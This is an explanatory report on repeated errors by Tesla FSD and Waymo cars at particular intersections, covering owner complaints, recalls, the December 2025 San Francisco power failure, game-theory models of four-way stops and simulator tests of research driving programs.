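The next month, Cook tried version 10.69.2.2 in heavy traffic and called the result "hundred-percent". Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta 10.69.2.2 vs Unprotected Left Turns with Chuck Cook* (2022) reports that his only reservation was an uncomfortable creep at the start.

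The car could succeed at this kind of turn and still drive badly elsewhere. Marquette University Law School's *A Glimpse into Tesla's New "Full Self Driving" Technology* (2022) describes a day spent riding with Cook, that November or earlier. The car managed unprotected left turns, but it also veered off a street into a motel car park and almost hit a parked car.

It is unclear whether the success lasted. CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Beta v12.3 at Challenging Unprotected Left Turns* (2024) reports that version 11 struggled with unprotected left turns and improved little despite Tesla's changes. This is hard to reconcile with Cook's verdict on the earlier version. The software may have become worse at the turn, or further tests may have revealed failures that did not occur in his first successful runs.

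A few good runs can't rule out a serious problem. If a car fails one turn in ten and each attempt is independent, it still has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of completing ten in a row. The chance of a run without failures doesn't drop below 5% until the run reaches 29 turns. Cook's tests would provide a useful failure rate if he published every attempt and someone counted them by software version.

By October 2025, Cook was testing version 14.1.2. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.1.2 exhibits impressive performance at unprotected left turns (video review)* (2025) called the car's handling of the turn "more than impressive". Tesla Oracle is an enthusiast site and its praise is not a measurement, but the account is consistent with a real improvement over several years.

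Tesla gave this turn unusual attention. Cook once saw a Model Y repeatedly driving his usual test loop, apparently with version 12 before he had it himself. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla tests FSD V12 on Chuck Cook's unprotected left turn* reported the sighting and said that he and Tesla's engineers had been training the software on the turn for more than a year. Better performance there could therefore reflect that training rather than general improvement. Checking this would require testing the same versions on similar turns where Tesla had not practised.

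### Complaints that outsiders cannot place

Most owners write a single complaint after a frightening moment, rather than filming a junction for years. A few of these complaints contain hints about what happened on other days.

On 7 January 2026, the owner of a new Model Y reported that FSD had stopped at a red light for a left turn "as it does normally", then accelerated into the intersection while the light was still red and cross traffic was moving. The owner braked hard and kept the car from going all the way in. The complaint, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11709468* (2026), suggests that the car had stopped and waited correctly at this light before. If so, the layout alone was not enough to cause the error, and something else must have differed that day, such as the movements of nearby cars or a new software version.

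Another owner described a similar wait at a Florida junction in May 2025. The car was first in line at a red light, in the left lane, and the rest of the roughly two-hour trip had gone well. NHTSA included this complaint (vindecoder.site, *NHTSA ODI #11664345*, 2025) in the list it sent to Tesla, but the public copy omits the intersection's name.

The missing locations make it almost impossible for outsiders to look for another case like Joppa. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11656974* (2025), a family was driving from Washington back to Boston when FSD approached a red light at about 70 mph without slowing. The driver stopped the car at the intersection. The public copy leaves the road and intersection blank, so a reader can't tell whether this was one of the Joppa incidents. The drive usually passes through Maryland, but it also passes through several other states.

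Tesla's redacted crash reports are no easier to group. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* on a Model Y in Los Banos, California, records the city, the speed and that the car hit a fixed object. An outsider can use such reports to count crashes by city, but not to tell whether two crashes happened at the same junction.

### How well each case meets the test

The cases meet the four conditions to different degrees. The last column shows how strong each case is as evidence that several cars made the same driving error at one place.

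| Case | Different cars | Same software version | Same manoeuvre | Known number of passes | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joppa | Not stated | Not stated | Red-light violations, but details not stated | No | Moderate |
| Culver City | Apparently yes | Not stated | Yes, stalling in a right turn | No | Moderate |
| Atlanta | Yes | Not stated | Yes, circling cul-de-sacs | Only a resident's estimate for one hour | None, because it was a routing error |
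| Cook's left turn | Mainly one car | No, he tested successive versions | Yes | Countable if he published every attempt | Weak for a fleet, useful for following changes over time |
| January 2026 complaint | No | Not stated | One failure after apparently normal stops | No | Weak |

The Joppa evidence rates as moderate despite its gaps because investigators examined the incidents and Tesla reportedly acted on them. A company is unlikely to change something at one intersection if it thinks nothing is wrong there. NHTSA could greatly strengthen the case, or refute it, by publishing the number of cars involved and their software versions. The Culver City evidence comes from witnesses and a television station, but the repeated manoeuvre is easier to identify.

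### Publicity, difficult junctions and heavy traffic

Publicity can make scattered errors look like a pattern. Futurism's *Tesla Drivers Say New Self-Driving Update Is Repeatedly Running Red Lights* describes an online thread in which one owner reported stopping the car before it ran a red light, and others replied that the same thing had happened to them. Their accounts may be true, but owners whose cars stopped correctly had little reason to reply. The reported errors also had no junction in common, so the thread is better evidence of a possible fault in the update than of a problem at one place.

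The same thing can happen with a single intersection. After a local station shows a stalled Waymo there, residents are more likely to film the next one. The number of videos may then rise even if the number of stalls stays the same. Reports from before the publicity, or footage from a fixed traffic camera, would be less affected.

Some junctions, such as Cook's left turn, are hard for human drivers as well as software, as Inverse noted. If human drivers also often run the light at Joppa, the signals may be badly placed, and the road authority could help everyone by moving them. This would explain why FSD fails there, but it would not show that the cars' errors are unrelated. Comparing the software with human drivers at the same junction would show whether it performs worse.

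Heavy Waymo traffic is a simpler explanation. More cars make more errors, even if the software gets no worse. Motor1, citing TechCrunch, put Waymo's fleet at about 3,000 robotaxis in February 2026, with more than 400,000 paid rides a week, and noted that viral clips of stopped cars had multiplied as the service expanded. By the time of the Atlanta complaints, Waymo claimed more than 500,000 weekly trips. At a constant error rate per trip, an increase from 400,000 to 500,000 would produce a quarter more errors. Waymo also keeps its cars near places where people often hail them, so far more of them pass through some junctions than others.

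Comparing errors per pass corrects for differences in traffic. A busy junction with ten stalls in 10,000 turns would generate more complaints than a quiet one with two stalls in 20, although each car is a hundred times more likely to stall at the quiet one. Heavy traffic can explain why a junction has many errors, but not why they are all the same. If the Waymos at Washington and Robertson stalled when turning right but passed through in other directions without trouble, something about that turn was probably stopping them.

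## Incidents at four-way stops, failed signals and police-directed intersections

A car can also get stuck at a junction with an ordinary layout if it can't work out with other road users who goes first. At an all-way stop, the right move for each driver depends on what the others are about to do, and the others may be waiting to see what that driver does.

### Two cars arrive together

Suppose cars A and B reach an all-way stop from different roads at the same moment, and their paths cross. Each can go or wait. The table shows how many seconds each car loses, with A's loss first. The figures are invented, with a collision counted as a loss of 1,000 seconds.

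| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −1,000, −1,000 (collision) | 0, −4 |
| **A waits** | −4, 0 | −6, −6 (deadlock) |

Two of the four outcomes work. In each, one car goes while the other loses four seconds, and neither could do better by changing only its own move. But the table is symmetrical, so the drivers can't use it to choose between these two outcomes. The legal rule that the driver on the left yields settles the choice, provided both drivers agree that they arrived together. If they disagree, both may wait or both may go.

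If *q* is the chance that B goes, A loses an average of 1,000*q* seconds by going and 4*q* + 6(1 − *q*) seconds by waiting. The two are equal when *q* = 6/1,002, or about 0.6%, so A should go only if it estimates at least a 99.4% chance that B will wait. If a collision instead counts as a loss of a million seconds, which is under 12 days and not excessive for a serious crash, the chance that B goes must be below about 6 in a million. Two cautious cars that both apply this test, and cannot make such a confident estimate, will end up in the deadlock square.

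### Creeping forward

When a self-driving car and another car are both stopped, the software can infer little from watching, because a driver about to go looks the same as one content to wait. Rolling slowly forward shows the other driver that the car intends to go and prompts a reaction. The car can still yield, because at 1 metre per second it stops within 25 centimetres once it starts braking at 2 metres per second squared.

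Suppose the software starts with a 50% chance that the other driver means to go. As the self-driving car creeps forward, a driver who means to go has a 90% chance of moving in any one second, while a driver who means to wait stays still 98% of the time. If the other car hasn't moved after one second, the chance that its driver means to go falls to about 9%. After two seconds it is 1%, and after three it is 0.1%, which meets the first threshold. Meeting the stricter threshold takes six seconds. Real drivers are less predictable than this. One who is looking at a phone may stay still for five seconds and then set off.

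Creeping only makes sense for a planner that accounts for its own effect on other road users. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of planning methods, distinguishes such planners from passive ones, which forecast other road users' behaviour as if the car's own actions did not affect it. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) simulated two cars meeting at an intersection without signals, from random starting positions. A planner designed to handle anything the other car might do crossed first in 2.6% of runs. One that actively probed the other car's intentions crossed first in 48.5%, close to the half one might expect between evenly matched drivers.

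The probing planner needed a lot of computing time. A third version, which probed at first and switched to the cautious planner as the cars drew close, cut that time by 79.3% and crossed first in 46.2% of runs. The opponents were simulated, and crossing first measures progress rather than safety, but the results suggest that a car can negotiate early and still be careful at the end.

### The freezing robot problem

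The calculation above doesn't work if the estimate can't fall far enough. Software that always reserves a 1% chance for something unexpected will never get its estimate below 0.6%, however long it monitors the junction. It will wait until the junction is empty, which may take a very long time on a busy road.

In 2015, The New York Times reported that a car from Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo, had been unable to get through a four-way stop in a 2009 test. The car kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept edging forward. In terms of the example, each small movement pushed the estimate back up. The drivers were probably behaving as people normally do at a four-way stop. This is a single anecdote about software that Google replaced long ago, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how current cars perform.

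Researchers call this the *freezing robot problem*. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described it in robots moving through crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements.

Uncertainty is one obvious explanation, though Trautman and Krause argued that it has little to do with the problem. As *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains, a cautious program predicts a wide range of possible paths for each person nearby, and together these ranges cover all the free space. Better predictions would narrow the ranges, but Trautman and Krause argued that even good predictions of each individual won't solve the problem.

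An all-way stop with a steady stream of cars illustrates the argument. Even if software knew exactly what each driver would do if its own car weren't there, it would predict that each driver would follow the last one across, leaving no gap. In reality, a gap appears because somebody lets the car in once it starts to move. Software that leaves out this cooperation can't find the gap, however accurate its forecasts are. At real junctions both explanations probably apply, since software can be unsure of a driver's intentions and also fail to allow for the driver's response.

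Extra caution can delay a car even when it prevents a collision. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes another simulated intersection, where a planner that prepared for the worst case avoided a collision by braking early and yielding completely, but then had to wait for the whole intersection to clear. The paper's method let the car make progress while keeping a safe alternative path available in case the other driver did something dangerous.

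Over time, people also learn to take advantage of a car that always yields. Soni and Fox (2026) tested a remedy from game theory in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. Their vehicle and a pedestrian approached the same point, and the vehicle repeatedly chose between a fast and a slow speed. It became more likely to slow down as the two got closer but was never certain to, so a pedestrian couldn't count on it to slow down.

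In the experiment, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a small real vehicle. When the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian passed first 57% of the time and the vehicle 43%. This split is weak evidence of who would go first on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer each time the pedestrian passed first and further away each time the vehicle did. The vehicle also travelled at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the participants had to take tiny steps to match it.

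Three emergency stops were perhaps more revealing, because all the participants involved said they had deliberately tested the person holding the stop control and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. This is direct but very limited evidence that people push harder against a machine when they know it will stop. A car can be firm without threatening pedestrians, for example by taking its turn promptly at an all-way stop when the turn is clearly its own.

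### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. This is sensible, but drivers must then work out who goes first, often across more lanes than an ordinary all-way stop has. With three lanes on each of four approaches, 12 cars can be at the front of their lanes at once.

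Waymo gave its first account three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and a fuller one in a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. In the filing, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The timeline below comes from the filing, except for the mayor's message, which comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

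| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have power cuts. |
| About 5 pm | The cars' requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down. |
| 5:46 pm | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. |
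| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars. |
| Next day | Service resumes, except in limited areas still without power. |

The requests at 5 pm went to *remote assistance*, staff who respond to the cars over a data connection. A car at a dark signal may send them a request to confirm that it can safely proceed, and it waits until someone answers. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

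The requests stopped working because they arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waymo hasn't published the real figures, but suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If 19 arrive each minute, they keep up. If 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five every minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are waiting. The next car to send a request will then wait seven and a half minutes. Each request may have been reasonable on its own, but the cars all had the same rule about when to send one, and the power cut triggered that rule in many of them at once.

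Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But it also logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, counting only those in which a car needed outside help to proceed. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the car in the rest.

Dividing 1,593 by 7,000 does not give a failure rate. Waymo says that the stops include cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers and ordinary traffic, and that it can't be certain the help was needed without an expert review of each stop. Waymo has not published how many stops came from waiting for confirmation and how many from drivers who wouldn't let the car in, but its account suggests that waiting for confirmation mattered more. If so, the freezing differed from Google's, because the cars were waiting for someone in an office rather than for the drivers around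 them.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. That fits the timeline, since Waymo kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after the requests surged. But engineers had also written the rule that made a car stand still until it got an answer. More staff would have shortened the queue of requests, and the delays would have done less harm if the cars had pulled out of the traffic lane while they waited.

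Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout and send this information to its cars. A single signal that appears dark could be a camera error, but in a district without power it is very probably dead, so a car has less need to request human help. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an internal alert, which should let the company act sooner. Waymo's filing describes both measures as already in place, but includes no test of them. Fewer requests also mean that the software makes more decisions without a human check, so if it handles a junction badly, nobody will be there to stop the car.

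### Recall 26E087: an officer out of sight

During the San Francisco power cut, police had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections. Police had already complained about how driverless cars behave in this situation. A deputy chief in the city told the Police Executive Research Forum that the cars had "tremendous trouble dealing with human traffic control", and described Waymos that stopped for his motorcycle officers at an intersection and then moved off again.

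On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed one recall over a similar sequence and another over closed freeway lanes. The first followed a collision in which the car had obeyed an officer but then lost sight of the officer, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488 and says each recall appears to cover the entire driverless fleet. The figure of nearly 3,000 also reported in the news is from NHTSA's inquiry into Waymos passing school buses.

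The fullest description of the crash is in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a mocking article on a car enthusiasts' site that summarises the filing. On 8 May 2026, officers were directing traffic at an intersection when one signalled the Waymo to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

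A May 2026 crash report from Austin, Texas, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces, probably describes the same collision, though the public copy omits the day. Police were directing traffic. The Waymo stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear and entered the intersection. Another car entered from the side on an officer's instruction, and the two cars collided as the Waymo slowed to let it pass. The Waymo was traveling at 8 mph. Waymo reported no injuries, but both cars had to be towed.

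If it is the same crash, the report Waymo filed in May left out that an officer had told the Waymo to stop and that the car lost sight of the officer. Someone reading it would think the car had misjudged a gap in traffic.

Waymo's car seems to have interpreted the officer's signal correctly and then failed to retain it. A human driver who has been told to stop knows that the instruction still applies when a bus passes in front of the officer. Software has to be designed to remember it. If the software works out the rules of the junction only from what its sensors currently detect, it loses the instruction when the officer is hidden. Waymo hasn't said whether its software worked this way. A hint from its slower, gesture-reading model may have expired once the officer was out of view.

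To retain the instruction, the software would need to record which approach it applied to and what would end it. The simplest ending is a wave from the officer. But if the officer walks away while a lorry blocks the view, and the signals go back to normal, a car waiting for a wave will stand there indefinitely. The software could drop the instruction after a time limit, but then the car might set off while the officer is still holding it back. It might be better to creep forward until the officer's position is visible again, or to ask remote assistance, though asking brings back the queue.

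The other vehicle came from behind an obstruction, so memory may not have been the only problem. Even without memory, the car might have avoided the crash if it had edged out far enough to see past the obstruction.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. The public accounts don't specify what the update changed or who counts as someone with authority. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A car that obeyed only people in uniform would ignore a road worker or a bystander helping after a crash, but it would be easy to misdirect a car that obeyed every confident gesture.

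### Going too soon and waiting too long

The Austin car went too soon, while many of the cars in San Francisco waited too long. Going too soon can cause a collision, which can injure or kill people and usually leaves damage and a crash report. Waiting too long usually causes a delay of only a few seconds and seldom appears in crash records.

The difference in harm between a needless wait and a collision gives designers a strong reason to prefer waiting. If a needless wait lasts six seconds and a collision is counted as a million seconds lost, about 167,000 needless waits equal one collision. But this counts only the delay to the waiting car. If ten cars are stuck behind it, each wait adds up to 66 seconds of delay, and the number falls to about 15,000. If one of those ten is an ambulance, lost seconds are no longer a sensible measure of the harm.

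At least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services during the San Francisco power cut, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo said that the surge in requests from its cars had slowed its responses to the hotline as well as to the cars.

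In its January filing, Waymo said it knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand. This is consistent with the city's count, because a car can block a fire engine without anyone moving it.

A *minimal risk condition* is the state that a driverless car should reach when it can't continue safely, usually by slowing down, pulling over or stopping. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails* that this approach assumes everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Their survey lists a driverless car that reportedly stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle, and about ten robotaxis that stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach in 2023. It also lists cars that failed to stop when they should have, such as those that drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires. Because the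 survey collects public reports of trouble, it can show that stopping is sometimes harmful but not how often.

Making the software bolder or more timid across the board only trades one error for the other. Tesla's rolling stop, the subject of a 2022 recall, saved time but increased the risk of going when the car should have waited. Waymo's school-bus recall involved cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that it had designed the cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. A feature meant to keep cars from blocking those vehicles may therefore have encouraged them to pass when the law required them to wait.

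Better information can reduce both errors. A car needs less help at a dead signal if it knows about the power cut. A car that remembers an officer's instruction won't set off too early, and if it can also tell when the officer has left, it won't wait too long. Creeping forward also provides information, because it gets the other driver to show what they intend to do before the car has to commit.

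### What carries over to Level 2 cars

The San Francisco backlog would not arise in the same way with Level 2 cars, because the person who can confirm that it is safe to go is already in the driver's seat. If FSD hesitates at a dead signal, the driver can press the accelerator, and if another motorist is unsure what the car will do, the driver can wave. A hesitation that might have left a driverless car blocking the street then lasts only a few seconds. There is no public record of these hesitations, so outsiders can't tell whether FSD freezes at four-way stops more or less often than Waymo's cars do.

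Pressing the accelerator is also risky. The software may be hesitating because it has detected a cyclist the driver hasn't noticed. A driver who has overridden nine pointless hesitations is likely to override the tenth without looking carefully.

Gestures can also lead to a collision, even when each person behaves sensibly. If the driver waves another car through just as the software takes its turn, both cars enter the intersection at once, which is the collision outcome in the payoff table.

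The problem of remembering an instruction carries over more directly, because any system that reacts to what its cameras show needs some way to remember an officer it can no longer see. FSD would lose a stop signal given 40 seconds earlier if its network stored only the half-minute of video in Elluswamy's illustration. No public test shows whether FSD has this weakness.

The driver of a Level 2 car remembers the officer and knows not to go even if the road looks empty, which is an advantage over a car with nobody in it. But the driver has just watched the software stop correctly, and so may be slow to brake if the car then sets off by itself.

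## Controlled tests of the software and of the supervising driver

In a simulator, and to some extent on a test track, researchers can replay a mistake with the other car two metres further away, which is impossible on a public road. They can find out whether the mistake happens every time or only with very specific timing, which can't be determined from the Joppa and Culver City reports. Other experiments test whether the supervising driver notices the mistake and stops the car.

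### Four driving programs in a simulator

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) tested the end-to-end research programs InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive in CARLA, a driving simulator. MILE's network outputs steering and acceleration commands directly, while the other three produce a path that a conventional controller follows. InterFuser also has a safety module that adjusts its speed, and LMDrive is built around a language model that can interpret images. The four programs have top speeds of only 4 to 6.5 metres per second (14 to 23 km/h).

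The researchers tested each program in four situations: merging onto a main road, changing lanes, crossing a road at a yield sign, and crossing at traffic lights. At the yield sign, they varied how far away a second car was on the priority road and how far beyond the junction a stationary car stood. The tested car started either at rest or moving at 4 metres per second with just enough room to stop.

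The tested car could always avoid a crash. The researchers measured how quickly each program accelerated and braked, then calculated when it was safe to go. For example, if the tested car needs five seconds to clear the junction and another car approaches at 6 metres per second, the tested car should wait unless the other car is at least 30 metres away.

Some simulator tests lack this safeguard. Li and colleagues also ran the four programs on the CARLA Leaderboard, a standard test with longer routes and ordinary traffic. Other vehicles caused 25 of the 104 crashes in normal traffic, but the scoring still penalised the tested program for them.

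### A difference of two and a half metres

The results for MILE when merging from rest show how much a small change in distance can matter. With the stationary car at least 40 metres beyond the junction, MILE did the following:

| Distance of the approaching car | What MILE did |
|---|---|
| 7.5 m | Waited |
| 10 m | Pulled out and hit the approaching car |
| 12.5 m | Pulled out safely |

MILE crashed in all 65 runs at 10 metres, five for each of 13 positions of the stationary car. It should have waited, as it did at 7.5 metres. A tester who tried only 7.5 and 12.5 metres would have concluded that MILE merges safely. At MILE's top speed, a car covers 2.5 metres in less than 0.4 seconds, so arriving slightly earlier or later would have avoided the crash.

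On a real road, this flaw would look like an occasional lapse. MILE behaves safely at 7.5 and 12.5 metres, so the distances at which it crashes span less than 5 metres. If approaching cars were equally likely to be anywhere within 100 metres at the moment of decision, MILE would crash less than 5% of the time. But every car running MILE would crash whenever another car was at one of the unsafe distances. A repeated identical error can therefore depend on the traffic as well as the place, and a driver who returns to the same junction may not see it again.

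InterFuser was less consistent. In one merging case, five runs with identical settings produced four outcomes, including a safe wait, a safe merge and a crash. CARLA can send a program slightly different sensor data for the same scene, so the researchers repeated each case. These small differences may be enough to change InterFuser's decision when it is close to switching from waiting to going.

### Results at yield signs and traffic lights

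MILE also had a sharp threshold at the yield-sign crossing. When it approached at 4 metres per second and the other car was 20 metres away, both cars were in the junction at once in every run. At 23.5 metres, it crossed safely every time, provided the road beyond was clear.

Across all the distances the researchers tried at that starting speed, MILE crossed safely in 86 of 180 cases (48%). It crashed in 15 and shared the junction with the other car in the remaining 79. InterFuser crossed safely in 305 of 825 runs (37%). These percentages depend on the distances chosen, and adding cases with the other car 60 or 80 metres away would probably raise them without any change to the software.

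None of the four end-to-end programs waited safely at the yield sign for the other car to pass. In an earlier study of four modular programs, three did so in at least some cases, though the modular programs also often broke the rules. The end-to-end programs made additional errors, such as leaving the road or turning when the route went straight. Eight research programs are too few to show which design is better, but the comparison does not support the idea that end-to-end training alone is enough to handle junctions.

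The traffic light turned yellow as the test began. It stayed yellow for three seconds, and then every light was red for two seconds. A car that crossed therefore had five seconds to clear the 20-metre-wide junction. The table combines the results for both starting speeds.

| Program | Runs without a recorded fault | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 140 of 150 | Sometimes failed to clear the junction in time |
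| MILE | 115 of 150 | Often failed to clear it in time, or got stuck |
| Transfuser | 140 of 140 | Nothing, but it always waited because it was too slow to cross |
| LMDrive | 0 of 150 | Failed to clear it in time, got stuck, or turned right instead of going straight |

InterFuser's high score is misleading. In a closer look, Li and colleagues found that InterFuser, MILE and LMDrive all drove through lights that were already red. The main test did not reveal this because it started with a yellow light that usually left enough time to cross, so a program that ignored traffic lights altogether could do well.

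The Leaderboard exposed the problem because its routes included ordinary red lights. In their worst results, LMDrive ran 2.89 red lights per kilometre, MILE 1.71, InterFuser 0.69 and Transfuser 0.21. Most of these lights had been red for some time, so misjudged yellows do not explain most of the violations. Transfuser had the fewest red-light violations but ran the most stop signs on one set of routes, at 1.54 per kilometre, so obeying one kind of signal is poor evidence that a program will obey another.

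The Leaderboard found few crashes at merges and crossings, but the targeted tests found many there. A company that relied on only one kind of test, whichever it chose, would miss serious faults.

These results can't give a failure rate for FSD or Waymo. Commercial systems are much faster than the four programs, and their training and safety checks differ. The simulated traffic also doesn't behave like human drivers. In the targeted tests, the second car ran the same program as the first, and on the Leaderboard, CARLA's own driving program controlled the ordinary traffic. A human driver might have braked for the tested car or waved it through, so the tests show little about the negotiation in the earlier payoff example.

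*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies stop signs, which the targeted tests left out. The paper rebuilds junctions from recordings of real drives and adds two-way stops, where only one of the two roads has stop signs. It trains a driving model on 43 junctions, uses eight more during development, and keeps seven for the final test.

Testing the model at junctions left out of its training helps distinguish a general fix from a local one. If the model improves only at the junctions it trained on, it may have learned those places rather than how to handle a stop sign. But the final test's 248 events come from only seven junctions. Two of those test whether the car stops, yields and then moves off, so even a perfect score on that task would cover only two layouts.

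### Tests made from crash reports

Researchers can also base tests on real crashes. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, started with 2,295 crash reports on driverless systems from NHTSA's records. They dropped 384 with redacted descriptions, then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could easily reproduce those movements. This left 235 crashes, 214 of them (91%) at intersections. That share is a poor guide to crashes in general because the researchers excluded reversing and other movements.

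A clustering program sorted the 235 reports into 20 groups by road type, vehicle movements, roadworks and the wording of the descriptions. Fourteen groups involved intersections. In the most common combination, with 104 reports, both vehicles were going straight through an intersection with no roadworks.

For each group, a language model wrote a short account of a crash, converted it into simulator settings, and adjusted the settings to bring the vehicles closer together. The driver under test was a simple rule-based program, not the software that was driving in the real crashes.

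Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched the intended road type and movements, but most did not reproduce a crash. Only four ended in a collision on the first attempt, including one at an intersection where the car was turning left through roadworks. In the other 13 intersection scenarios, the vehicles stayed at least 3.6 metres apart even after the adjustment. Parashar and Fan acknowledge that they had too little control over the tested car's movements to replicate the crashes fully.

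The accounts were also partly fictional. The original reports for one group contained no useful detail, so the language model invented a driver who entered against the signal and braked in the middle of the junction. The scenarios are therefore closer to tests inspired by crash reports than to reconstructions. They may still help find weaknesses. The tested program braked early and erratically for distant cross traffic and often hit traffic cones.

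Outsiders could not easily do the same for FSD, because Tesla redacts the descriptions in its Level 2 crash reports. The choice of records also affects how much attention intersections receive. NHTSA (2026) compared datasets for planning Level 2 tests and classed 9% of the cases in a national database of fatal crashes as intersection-related, and 37% of those in a set of crashes and near-crashes involving cars with Level 2 systems. The agency warns that the datasets are not directly comparable.

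### Cars on sale, on tracks and roads

Tests of production cars use the actual production software, but they usually cover far fewer situations. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test of FSD with a dummy vehicle and a dummy child at Mcity, a test track in Michigan. FSD drove at about 20 mph and passed all ten sampled cases, stopping when the dummy vehicle drove aggressively across its path.

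This is a good result, but as with Chuck Cook's left turns in Jacksonville, ten successes in a row can't rule out frequent failures.

NHTSA has added driver-assistance tests to its safety-rating programme for new cars. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*, the 2026 Model Y was the first to pass. Electrek's *Tesla Model Y first to pass NHTSA's new ADAS tests* lists the four tests as automatic braking for pedestrians, lane keeping, blind-spot warning and blind-spot intervention. None of them measures how a car responds to a traffic light or stop sign, so passing them is no evidence about the red-light errors that NHTSA is investigating.

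*Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* (2025) tested the feature by driving a Tesla towards signals and signs on roads with different speed limits, recording its movements and video from the driver's viewpoint. The study used these recordings to model how the car stops, accelerates and follows other cars near intersections. It found a 90-metre threshold for following the car ahead, and more cautious behaviour when accelerating than when stopping. The results are useful for simulating the feature's normal behaviour, but they don't include a rate of wrong decisions.

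AMCI Testing, a company that compares vehicles, has tested FSD on public roads. In one test reported by InsideEVs, FSD ran a red light at night although its cameras had clearly detected the lights. AMCI's director said that FSD could handle the same intersection many times and then "inexplicably fail the next time".

MILE's results suggest one way this could happen. If FSD has a similar narrow range of distances at which it makes the wrong choice, it would succeed repeatedly until another car happened to be in that range. The failure would seem inexplicable to a tester who hadn't measured the distance. But FSD could also behave like InterFuser and vary even when the traffic is the same, and the reported test can't distinguish between these explanations.

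AMCI thinks FSD has since improved. CCJ's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* reports that AMCI was highly impressed by the software's performance in good conditions but still found basic problems with route planning. AMCI had not yet tested the newer software in rain or fog.

Other road tests are weaker evidence. In a 90-minute drive in Los Angeles, documented by Forbes and described by Asianet Newsable, a Model Y running FSD 13.2.9 ignored traffic signals and failed to stop for a school bus's flashing sign. The Dawn Project, which campaigns against FSD, supplied the car, and its leader counted seven safety-critical errors. The errors may well be real, but a single drive arranged by a critic can't show how common they are.

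An owner's account can suggest what to test. In August 2026, a writer for CleanTechnica (2026) described FSD 14.3.7 going straight through an intersection in Iron Mountain, Michigan, from a lane marked for right turns. He had also occasionally seen an older version choose the wrong lane, and he suspected that the map lacked the turn lane. Tesla could check this by driving the same approach with the lane added to the map, then without it. If the error occurred only when the map lacked the lane, correcting the map would fix the problem there, but FSD might still miss lane markings at other intersections.

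A tester could also count failures at one unusual junction. If the software had no failures in 300 independent passes, its failure rate there would probably be below 1%. The passes should include different traffic and light, because 300 drives through an empty junction at noon would never trigger an error like MILE's. Tesla already separates the results of its European fixed-route tests by weather and time of day.

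### How quickly people take over

At a junction, Level 2 software may misread the road or make a bad plan without alerting the driver to take over, which is known as a *silent failure*. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on such failures. In one, people doing another task responded more slowly when lane keeping failed and strayed out of their lane more often. In another, people supervising automation braked later than people driving manually.

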